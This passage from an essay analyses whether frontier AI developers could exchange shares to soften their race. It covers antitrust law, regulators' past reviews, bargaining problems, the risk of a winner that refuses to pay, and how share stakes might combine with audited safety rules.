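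A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a simple exchange of shares, since the exchange leaves each company free to choose its own prices and pace of development. If the companies also promised each other to slow down, that promise might be illegal per se.

This gives a passive stake a possible legal advantage over an agreement to slow down. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme, proposed by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers stop work on a type of model when tests show that it has dangerous capabilities:

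- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This raises little concern, because section 1 requires an agreement.
- The developers sign a contract to pause together. This risks per se condemnation as a restriction on output.
- Each developer hires the same outside auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failed test at any of them. The developers would have a better argument for the rule of reason, especially if the tests left the auditor no discretion.
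- The law requires a pause. Complying with it breaks no antitrust rule.

After exchanging shares, A and B could each slow down independently, as in the first version, because falling behind would cost their owners less. They would have to agree to exchange the shares, but not on the pace of research. But a court that saw the exchange as a disguised agreement to slow down could treat it much more harshly.

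The best-known ruling on safety as a defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society banned its members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers would be making much the same argument if they defended their shared stakes by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

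### The EU and the UK

The EU's merger rules apply only when a company gains control of another, meaning the ability to exercise decisive influence over it. Mutual holdings of 20 per cent with no special rights would rarely give control. When the airline Ryanair held nearly 30 per cent of its competitor Aer Lingus, the European Commission found that it couldn't order Ryanair to sell the shares, because the stake didn't give Ryanair control.

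The EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements could still apply. In 1987, the Court of Justice ruled on a tobacco company's stake in a competitor. It held that buying such a stake isn't automatically unlawful but can be if the stake becomes a way to influence the competitor's commercial behaviour. In June 2025, the Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for agreeing not to hire each other's staff, exchanging sensitive information and dividing up markets. Delivery Hero first held a minority stake in Glovo, and the Commission found that this stake had made the collusion easier. If AI developers exchanged shares, they would need strict limits on contact with each other.

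EU law also exempts agreements that bring benefits, if consumers receive a fair share of them, the restriction is necessary and enough competition remains. In 1999, the Commission used this exemption to let manufacturers agree to stop making their least efficient washing machines, partly for the environmental benefit. This is a rare example of a regulator accepting an agreement to stop selling something for a public purpose. But the agreement covered only one class of product, while a shared stake could weaken competition across everything two developers sell.

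The UK can intervene at a lower level of influence than the EU. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, provided the companies also meet a test of size or market share. It then assesses whether the deal is likely to lessen competition substantially. Under its guidance, the CMA may examine any shareholding of 15 per cent or more, and it considers votes, board seats and other sources of influence. UK authorities made the broadcaster Sky reduce a 17.9 per cent stake in its rival ITV to below 7.5 per cent, and made Ryanair cut its Aer Lingus stake to 5 per cent. A and B would therefore face a real risk of a UK review, though a smaller one if their shares carried no votes.

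### How regulators have treated AI stakes

Regulators have looked closely at the biggest investments in AI developers and have so far left them in place. In January 2025, FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google in Anthropic. They found that the deals gave the investors shares of revenue or profit and some consultation or control rights, and that the developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff worried that other companies might struggle to get computing power and skilled engineers, that the developers might find it harder to switch supplier, and that investors could see sensitive information. They didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law, and they focused more on the supply of computing power than on whether an investor would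 compete less hard against a developer it had invested in.

The CMA reviewed the same three relationships and closed each case without deciding whether the stake harmed competition:

| Relationship | Date of decision | Why the CMA stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
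| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, but had not since moved up to controlling OpenAI's policy |

The Justice Department came closest to forcing a sale of shares in a competing AI developer. After a court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the department proposed in November 2024 making Google sell its AI holdings, including its Anthropic shares. It dropped the demand in March 2025, saying that a ban on such holdings could have unintended consequences in a changing industry, and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments. The judge's September 2025 remedy did not require Google to sell its stake in Anthropic.

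This record shows that regulators will tolerate a large one-way stake with limited rights, but it is weaker evidence that they would tolerate a mutual stake between the two leaders. Google and Amazon could argue that their investments gave a smaller competitor money and computing power, while an exchange of shares would bring neither leader any money.

Enforcement in 2026 has concentrated on matters other than AI developers' shares in their rivals. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported in April that Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was open to "creative solutions" on information-sharing among AI companies but intended to keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations". The FTC later opened an investigation of several leading AI companies over unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker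 Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

*The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, argues that existing financial links between the major developers make their cooperation on safety more worrying. On this view, companies that share profits and also help set the tests for each other's models have both a motive and an opportunity to hold back competition.

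### Making room for safety cooperation

Felstead thinks most joint safety work is probably legal already, but developers avoid it because they can't be sure. He would start with the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a US law that protects joint research and production. It guarantees that courts will judge such a venture by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government owe damages only for the actual harm, instead of three times that amount, and can recover legal fees in some cases if they win.

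The Act would cover two developers that designed safety tests together, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress add an exception for pauses linked to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, if the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

He also considers a full exemption for sharing information about the risks of advanced models, based on the one Congress created for cybersecurity threats in 2015. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed something similar. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported in September that their bill would cover information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. It also reported that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill.

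Regulators could act without Congress. Until December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department had joint guidelines for collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for deals that they would normally leave alone. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20 per cent. Another covered joint research if at least three independent groups were doing comparable work. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that the FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opposed withdrawing the guidelines. It argues that a new version could include a safe harbour for AI safety research. The agencies began asking for comments on new guidelines in February 2026. They were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

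None of these proposals is designed for shareholdings. The research Act protects contracts for joint research, testing or production, which doesn't include buying a fifth of a competitor. Two developers could set up a jointly owned safety laboratory under the Act, but its profits wouldn't depend on which of them won the race. They could also build their most advanced models through a jointly owned company, which would give both a share of the profits from those models. That would be close to a merger, and section 7 would still apply.

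Felstead's pause exception wouldn't cover shared stakes either. It would protect an agreement to stop work after a particular danger appeared, whereas a shareholding weakens competition all the time. An information-sharing exemption would let A tell B about a dangerous flaw, but it wouldn't give either company a share of the other's profits.

A *business review* is more flexible. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. The department may say that it doesn't intend to, that it would, or that it won't commit itself. Felstead observes that most requests concern joint ventures or information sharing but that other plans can qualify, so two developers could in principle ask about an exchange of non-voting shares. A favourable answer would describe only the department's current intentions, so it wouldn't stop a later administration, a state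 or a private company from suing.

Congress would probably have to pass a new law to permit shared stakes. The law could limit the stakes to a fixed percentage of non-voting shares, ban any exchange of prices or research plans, let a regulator end the arrangement, and expire unless Congress renewed it. No proposal by Felstead or the two senators goes that far.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Most of it covers each company's internal practices, including monitoring its models and using outside auditors. But the companies also agreed to meet and "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

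Those meetings raise antitrust questions. A common test for detecting dangerous behaviour would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. A shared rule on when to release models would be much closer to an agreement to restrict output. The companies could also choose standards that cost them little but would ruin a smaller developer that has no say in the decision.

The president's signature wouldn't settle these questions. When oil companies argued in 1940 that officials had known of and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. Only Congress can grant immunity, and the accord is a voluntary document with no legal force. The research Act gives some protection to bodies that set standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies taking part, and private meetings of six companies might not qualify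 as such a process.

The accord's published terms don't address companies owning shares in one another. Nvidia's presence is still awkward, since it supplies the other signatories and owns part of at least two of them. In December, the Justice Department published guidance on AI that cites the accord. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance explains how prosecutors will judge companies' efforts to obey existing law and creates no new legal obligations. It therefore gives the signatories no permission to coordinate.

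### Does safety justify an exception?

In September, Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The case for a waiver is that antitrust law mostly protects customers from high prices and poor products, while a catastrophe could hurt everyone. The law does more harm than good if fear of a lawsuit stops developers from preventing a catastrophe.

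Suppose mutual holdings between A and B raised their customers' bills by $10 billion a year for five years, and a disaster would cost the world $5 trillion. The holdings would cost customers $50 billion in total, so the public would benefit overall if the holdings lowered the chance of a disaster by more than one percentage point. A court applying section 7 wouldn't normally make this comparison, however large the reduction in risk.

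Opponents doubt the developers' motives. Ferguson told an audience in Washington that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time were seeking "barriers to entry" against future competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies with similar commercial interests writing the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out.

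Supporters can answer that a narrow exception needn't protect such abuses. Felstead says AI developers should remain subject to antitrust scrutiny, and his conditions for a pause are meant to make false safety claims easier to detect. Amodei suggests the government could mediate between companies.

Antitrust lawyers most often reply that the companies don't need an exception. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that "the antitrust laws don't prohibit" legitimate collaboration on safety. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair under Biden, also considers existing law sufficient. OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance from the agencies.

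This reply works well for joint testing and warnings about threats, but less well for slowing down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court might treat a coordinated slowdown as a restriction on output, which a safety justification would be unlikely to save. The companies seem to have reached a similar view. In mid-September, Stanley Woodward, the head of the antitrust division, was still waiting for any of them to request a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

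Opponents of an exemption also say that if the danger is real, the government can require every developer to take the same precautions, and obeying such a law raises no antitrust problem. One of the Chamber's experts prefers a law, arguing that the major developers have already shown they won't put safety first. Outsiders also wouldn't have to trust a private deal. Supporters of cooperation can reply that waiting for a law is risky too, because Trump opposes new restrictions on AI, and in September Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI bill before the end of the year.

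An exception for shareholdings would be harder to defend than one for safety talks or a temporary pause. A pause can cover one dangerous type of model and end when the developers have fixed the problem. A 20 per cent stake would weaken competition in every product the two companies sell, for as long as they kept the shares. It would also give the leading developers a common interest in keeping newcomers out, and more money to lobby for rules that did so.

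Supporters could argue that letting competitors buy each other's shares concentrates power less than a merger would. That is a fair argument if a merger is the realistic alternative, but the case is much weaker if the alternative is regulation that applies to everyone.

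## What else could prevent such an arrangement or rob it of effect?

If competition law allowed developers to exchange shares, they would still have to agree on terms, and the developer in the lead has the least reason to sign. Nobody seems to have worked those terms out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists "benefit sharing and windfall allocation between companies" as a way to make the race less winner-takes-all, but only as a question for research. A signed deal could still fail, either because the people who run the companies want things other than money or because the winner refuses to pay.

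### Bargaining over a likely win

Suppose developer A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100 and developer B has the other 30 per cent, ignoring the risk of disaster for now. If the two groups of owners swap a quarter of their shares, B's owners expect 40 instead of 30, but A's owners expect 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 25 = 60 instead of 70, so they give up 10 for a calmer race.

They might think that worthwhile. Suppose that without the swap, the race is equally likely to end safely or in a disaster that wipes out the prize. A's owners then expect 35. With the swap, they expect 60 multiplied by the chance of a safe ending, so they gain only if it raises that chance above 58 per cent.

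Unequal terms would suit them better. If A's owners give 15 per cent of A for 35 per cent of B, the two sides exchange shares of equal value, since 0.15 × 70 and 0.35 × 30 are both 10.5. For each group, winning is then worth 50 more than losing, as it is after the equal swap. But neither group loses value in the exchange itself, so both gain if the race becomes even slightly safer.

The table repeats these calculations for other odds. The last column gives B's enmity after an exchange of equal value, where enmity is its owners' loss from coming second as a fraction of their loss from a disaster.

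| A's chance of winning | Chance of a safe ending above which A's owners gain from an equal swap of a quarter | Exchange of equal value | B's enmity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% of A for 25% of B | 0.67 |
| 70% | 58% | 15% of A for 35% of B | 0.77 |
| 90% | 64% | 5% of A for 45% of B | 0.91 |

A deal is easiest to reach before anyone knows who will lead. At even odds, an equal swap costs neither side anything, so there is no price to negotiate. If A is favoured 90 to 10, B's owners give away nearly half of B and get only 5 per cent of A. They have less to lose in a disaster and still receive almost nothing if A wins, so B has nearly as much financial reason to gamble as before. A late deal is therefore less useful as well as harder to reach, since a developer that is far behind may be the one most tempted to gamble.

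(A leader can sometimes gain by giving shares away, as in the earlier calculation for Karnofsky's imagined company Magma. That calculation assumed that everyone could see how far ahead Magma was.)

### Disagreement about what the shares are worth

Real developers don't know their odds, and each probably rates its own chances highly. Suppose A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, while B thinks its own chance is 40 per cent. A would want at least 4 per cent of B for every 1 per cent of itself that it gives up, but B would give at most 1.5 per cent. If the race would otherwise end safely half the time, an exchange that halves the gap between winning and losing will satisfy both sides only if they expect it to raise the chance of a safe ending to at least about 55 per cent.

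Share values also change fast enough to make any exchange ratio the parties fix outdated. In a comment on Bostrom's paper on open global investment, Wei Dai recalls that Anthropic was valued at $1 billion in its first funding round and was planning a round at $170 billion in 2025. After its first day on Nasdaq in November 2026, the company was worth $1.27 trillion. Anyone who had traded away Anthropic shares at the 2025 price would have felt cheated, unless the shares they got in return had risen as much.

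Stock market prices may be the best way to agree on how many shares each side should give. Once OpenAI is listed, as Anthropic now is, owners could exchange shares of equal market value in several monthly instalments. No single day's price would then matter much, and neither side would have to convince the other of its odds of winning the race. The instalments shouldn't run for years, though, because a developer could get more of its rival's shares for each of its own by rushing out an impressive model before the next instalment.

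### Fear of leaks

The buyer of a private company usually wants to see its accounts, contracts and plans. AI developers closely guard their most valuable plans, which concern unreleased models. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in August 2025 because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. Bostrom lists the risk of revealing strategic information to competitors among the drawbacks of a stock market listing.

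Inside information about a rival could also change the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a competitor may invest too much in capability if it overestimates its rival, so an accurate valuation might lead it to invest less. They add that a competitor that learns it is far behind may give up, which also lowers the risk. But a developer that learns it is only slightly behind might speed up.

The parties could avoid most of this disclosure by hiring an outside firm to examine both companies and report only an exchange ratio. Merging companies often use a separate "clean team" to handle sensitive information in a similar way. Once the exchange is complete, a passive stake gives its holder no further access to such information.

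### Developers that stay out

A deal between two developers doesn't slow a third. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds that when one lab holds back slightly, its rivals may not slow down and may even speed up.

When one lab slows, each rival's chance of winning rises, which affects the rival's incentive to speed up in two opposing ways. A head start changes a lab's odds most when its chance is near a half, so a rival whose chance rises from a third gains more from each month of speed. But the rival also expects more in total, so that gain is smaller relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe. Gan shows that when N labs start out equal, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the basic value that every lab keeps. That threshold is three times the basic value with three labs and eight times with four, so outsiders are more likely to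 respond to restraint by speeding up when there are more labs.

A trailing developer outside the arrangement can also undermine a leader's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a pattern in which the follower always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research supports and then pauses. The pause ends when either safety research or the follower catches up, so it is shorter when the follower moves faster.

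One possible remedy, which has no particular author, is a pool that is open to every developer but gives later entrants worse terms. Each member would contribute a fifth of its shares and receive units in the pool. A developer that joined in the first year might get full value for its shares, while one that joined a year later might get 90 per cent, with the rest going to earlier members. This dilution would discourage developers from waiting to see who was ahead. It wouldn't affect the shares of a company that never joined, and it wouldn't worry a company that was sure of winning. The penalty would also need a limit, or it would eventually keep out the developers that members most wanted to include.

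*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) deals with outsiders differently, by proposing an intermediary that arranges for labs to share computing power and data and excludes any lab that bypasses it from future deals. In the model, labs do better by using the intermediary than by dealing directly or refusing to cooperate. This depends on direct deals being expensive to agree and verify, and on the benefits of sharing being well above the intermediary's fee. The scheme also has to start before progress becomes too fast. It doesn't involve shareholdings, though the intermediary could presumably run a share pool too.

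### New money and old shares

Buying newly issued shares can speed up a race by funding the rival's computing power. Google paid $10 billion for less than 1 per cent of Anthropic alongside the company's listing. If Anthropic issued those shares itself, it gained $10 billion to spend, while the purchase lowered Google's enmity by less than 0.01. In a race where more computing power means faster progress, such a purchase seems to harm safety more than it helps.

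Buying existing shares funds AI development less directly than buying new ones, because the money goes to the sellers rather than the company. One commenter on Bostrom's paper suggests that governments could invest this way to avoid speeding up AI progress. But a very large purchase pushes up the share price, which lets the company raise more money the next time it issues shares, and the sellers may invest their cash in another AI developer.

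Exchanging existing shares avoids both problems because no cash changes hands. It may still make later fundraising a little easier, since owners who have spread their risk might accept a lower return. The *Pigouvian Matchmaker* proposal addresses this kind of side effect more directly by having its intermediary charge a fee that matches the extra risk of catastrophe from the faster progress that cooperation brings. ("Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm other people.) A regulator could in principle charge a similar fee on purchases of new shares, though it would have to put a price on the risk.

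A stake might also discourage criticism. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper warns that investors in a leading lab lose money if they criticize it or lobby for rules that would lower its value, and may be excluded from later funding rounds. Suppose A owns a fifth of OpenAI, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and discovers a dangerous flaw in an OpenAI model. A public warning that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost A $25 billion. Competitors now have a commercial reason to expose each other's failures, and shared stakes would weaken it. The agreement could require each developer to report such flaws to a regulator, but someone would have to detect any failure to report.

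### Founders who want more than money

A stake changes only what people earn from a rival's success. At Anthropic, the co-founders hold most of the votes, so their reasons for building AI probably matter more than those of the other shareholders. Wei Dai's story suggests that non-financial motives can be strong in this field. He turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation because he didn't want to add to the risk from AI or signal approval of another lab.

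*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a reason to race that profit sharing does not remove. If only one group can control a powerful system, competitors may race to decide how the world first uses it. The paper suggests designing systems that several parties can control together, such as systems that accept information about the beliefs and values of many users. This would give the loser some say in what the winner's AI does. But shared control requires much closer contact between companies than a passive stake does, and the paper warns that it could lead to collusion.

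Founders may also race because they think their rivals are careless. Suppose A's founder, who also owns A, thinks a win for A has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster and a win for B has a 40 per cent chance. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner's owners, and the founder values a disaster at −200 whoever causes it. Without a stake in B, the founder values a win for A at 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 and a win for B at −0.4 × 200 = −80, a gap of 150.

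If the founder held half of each company, these values would be 25 and −50. Complete financial sharing removes only half of the gap, because the founder still wants to keep B away from a technology that B might mishandle. B's founder may believe the same about A.

Labs might trust each other more if they knew each other better. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that joint research can reduce hostility between labs and give each an interest in the others' commitment to safety. But closer contact could also confirm a founder's suspicions about a rival.

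### Pay in the company's own shares

An exchange of stakes between outside investors could leave researchers' own financial interests unchanged. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, technology companies commonly pay staff partly in company shares, which can bring a large windfall when the company goes public or is sold. These plans often give staff no formal say in the company's decisions.

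If outside investors in A and B swap a quarter of their shares but A's researchers still hold only A shares, the researchers have as much reason to hurry as before, because their shares are still worth 100 or nothing depending on who wins. A mutual cross-holding would automatically give them a stake in B, because part of B's value would belong to A. If each company owned a quarter of the other, A's shares, including the researchers', would be worth 80 if A won and 20 if B won. This is a reason to prefer cross-holdings to owner-level swaps, even though a swap of the same size lowers the owners' enmity more.

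Developers could also pay executives partly in an index of developers. An executive who received 60 per cent of their shares in A and 40 per cent in an index divided equally between A and B would in effect hold 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B. Counting only money, their enmity would fall to 0.75, the same as for the owners after mutual cross-holdings of a quarter.

The contract would have to stop the executive from selling the index and buying more A shares. If only one company paid this way, it might lose ambitious recruits to a rival that offered its own fast-rising stock. If the developers agreed to adopt it, they would be coordinating on pay, which competition authorities also dislike. This kind of pay therefore seems more practical for a few senior managers who decide when to release models than for thousands of researchers.

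Financial commitments could push managers to race even if they have no personal stake in winning. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. It concludes that this capital "bets on speed". Shares in a rival produce no cash until the holder sells them or the rival pays a dividend, so they don't help a manager who needs more revenue next year. Contracts that let a developer delay its purchases when it slows down might help more, though suppliers would presumably charge for that flexibility.

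### A winner that doesn't pay

Shared stakes work only if the losers expect the winner to pay them. Suppose two groups of owners swap a quarter of their shares, but each group thinks there is only an even chance that the winner will honour the loser's stake. The loser then expects 12.5% of the winning company's value instead of 25%, and the winner expects to keep 87.5% instead of 75%. This gives them the same incentives as a fully reliable swap of an eighth of their shares.

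A winner could cheat minority shareholders without openly seizing their shares. It might never pay a dividend, issue new shares cheaply to insiders, or move its most profitable work into another company that they control. Lawyers call the last of these "tunnelling". A commenter on Bostrom's paper warns that the builders of a superintelligent system could design it to serve themselves at the expense of other shareholders. Bostrom accepts that tunnelling is always a concern in companies, but points out that officials and heads of other organisations misuse their positions too.

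His example of a broken promise between governments concerns the atomic bomb. In agreements of 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that their countries would continue "full cooperation" on atomic energy after the war unless both agreed to stop. The United States cut Britain off in 1946, after the project had succeeded, and Britain had to develop its own weapons at great expense.

Bostrom thinks private shareholders have better protection. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate people whose property it takes, and foreigners can sue in American courts. But compensation can be slow. In 1980, the Sioux won a ruling over the army's seizure of the Black Hills about a century earlier. Courts might also be too weak or too slow to restrain a company whose AI had given it decisive power.

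A developer could undo the arrangement by selling its shares in a rival as soon as it expected to win. An independent trust is best suited to preventing this. It could hold each developer's shares in its rivals and refuse to sell them until an agreed date. It could also vote none of the shares, and sue on behalf of a loser that could no longer afford lawyers. Bostrom similarly suggests that nonprofit organisations with a mission to benefit humanity should acquire a significant part of an AI company. Neither a trust nor a nonprofit could force payment from a winner that the courts couldn't control.

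### Why shared technology can hold where payments fail

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from 2022, examines promises that no court can enforce. In its model, two states invest in AI research, and one starts ahead. Each discovery brings some benefit and has a small, unknown chance of being the last step to transformative AI, which gives the winner a lasting advantage and harms the loser. Research also causes accidents that hurt both sides.

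Suppose the leader pays the laggard to stop research. The leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap between them grows and the laggard becomes less of a threat. The leader might pay 10 a year when it is one discovery ahead and 5 when it is two ahead. It would pay nothing when it is three ahead, because the laggard would then be too far behind to bother racing. A laggard that is two discoveries behind knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this, so it doesn't pay when it is two ahead. The same reasoning then applies when it is one ahead, so the leader never pays at all.

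Suppose the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The laggard does no research but never falls further behind, so it can still threaten to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, and that threat keeps the leader sharing. The leader is still first to transformative AI, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's accidents.

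Stafford and Trager find that payments are most likely to break down when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. In other cases payments and technology sharing both work, and in some only payments do. The size of the lead also matters. In one of their examples, a laggard one discovery behind rejects a sharing deal and races, because it might win. A leader three or more ahead refuses to share, because it no longer fears the laggard. Both accept only when the gap is two. Sharing can sometimes work without monitoring, but not if the laggard has enough to gain from secret research.

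The result weakens the case for a share of profits that the winner pays only at the end, when the loser can no longer threaten to race. It applies less to two American companies, because a court can enforce a shareholder's rights, and Stafford and Trager make an exception for payments under contracts that a government will enforce. That exception does not hold if the parties are governments or the winner has become more powerful than the courts.

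Gan's model suggests another reason to share technology. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research added. The labs would then slow to the pace that maximised their combined payoff, as they would under equal ownership of every lab. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes, on similar logic, that a lab using a new model internally should have to let researchers at other labs use it too. Gan warns that in practice labs would publish with delays and keep some work private, and that foreign competitors could read what they published.

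Stafford and Trager's historical example is the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The first American and Soviet draft offered other countries little in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Several countries that could soon have built them objected, and the final text promised help with civilian nuclear technology. Historians disagree about how central that promise was, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. AI developers would have even more trouble separating safe from dangerous knowledge, because older training methods can still help a lagging developer build its next model.

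### American and Chinese shareholders

Shared stakes between an American and a Chinese developer would face most of these obstacles. Bostrom explains that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, can stop a foreign investor from taking control of an American company and sometimes from buying a large minority stake. It can also cap the holding or restrict the investor's votes and access to information. A passive stake would be more likely to be approved because it already has some of these restrictions. Even so, a Chinese company's purchase of a fifth of OpenAI would be hard to present as routine.

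Investment in the other direction is restricted too. US Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 banned Americans from making some investments in Chinese AI companies and required them to report others. China's government reviews foreign investments that would give the investor control of important information technology. A mutual holding would therefore need the support of both governments.

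Even if the arrangement were approved, either side might doubt that its shares would survive a crisis. American law lets the president freeze foreign-owned assets in a national emergency, which is probably when the reassurance of holding shares would matter most. A commenter on Bostrom's paper argues that foreign investors in a Chinese company would have even less protection, because property rights are weaker in China and the Communist Party interferes more. Bostrom replies that this makes such an arrangement less likely but no less desirable.

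Governments also want military and political advantages that dividends can't replace, so a government might keep its own project even if its shareholding were secure. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

Investors can sometimes get around limits on direct stakes by buying shares in listed companies that own part of a developer. Someone who buys 1 per cent of Alphabet also gets an indirect claim on about 0.13 per cent of Anthropic. That is far too little to change a government's plans, although Bostrom hopes that wider ownership among political and business elites would give them personal reasons to oppose hostile acts. For rival states, agreeing to share some technology and inspect each other's projects looks more promising than exchanging shares. *Who Can Say No?* points out that the United States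 and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987.

### Stakes with audited safety rules

An auditor could address the distrust that shareholdings don't remove. In the earlier example, A's founder thought a win for B was four times as likely to end in disaster as a win for A. Suppose audited rules lower the risk of disaster from a win for B to 10 per cent, and the founder believes this. The table shows how much more the founder would then value a win for A than a win for B.

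| | No shared stake | Half of each company |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 150 | 75 |
| Audits | 90 | 0 |

The two measures remove the founder's reason to race only when combined. This depends on the founder believing the auditor, so the auditor would need real access to both companies and no financial interest in either. Developers might accept a less demanding first step. *Who Can Say No?* describes one in which a laboratory discloses how it governs itself but not what its models can do, so it gives away little by going first.

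*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows why audits alone may disappoint. Gan applies its model to the White House Accord, which provides for outside auditors but doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, the most the model allows. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 per cent.

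If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would race faster and cancel between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. A shared stake could reduce this response, because it lowers what each lab gains from speed. The model doesn't test how well audits would work in practice.

The two measures could also share an enforcement mechanism. If a developer failed an audit or refused to undergo one, the trustee could transfer another 2 per cent of its shares to the other members. For a company worth $1.25 trillion, that would be a $25 billion penalty, and it would take effect during the race instead of after it. This is only a possibility, and it would put great pressure on the auditor, since every failed audit would make the other members richer.
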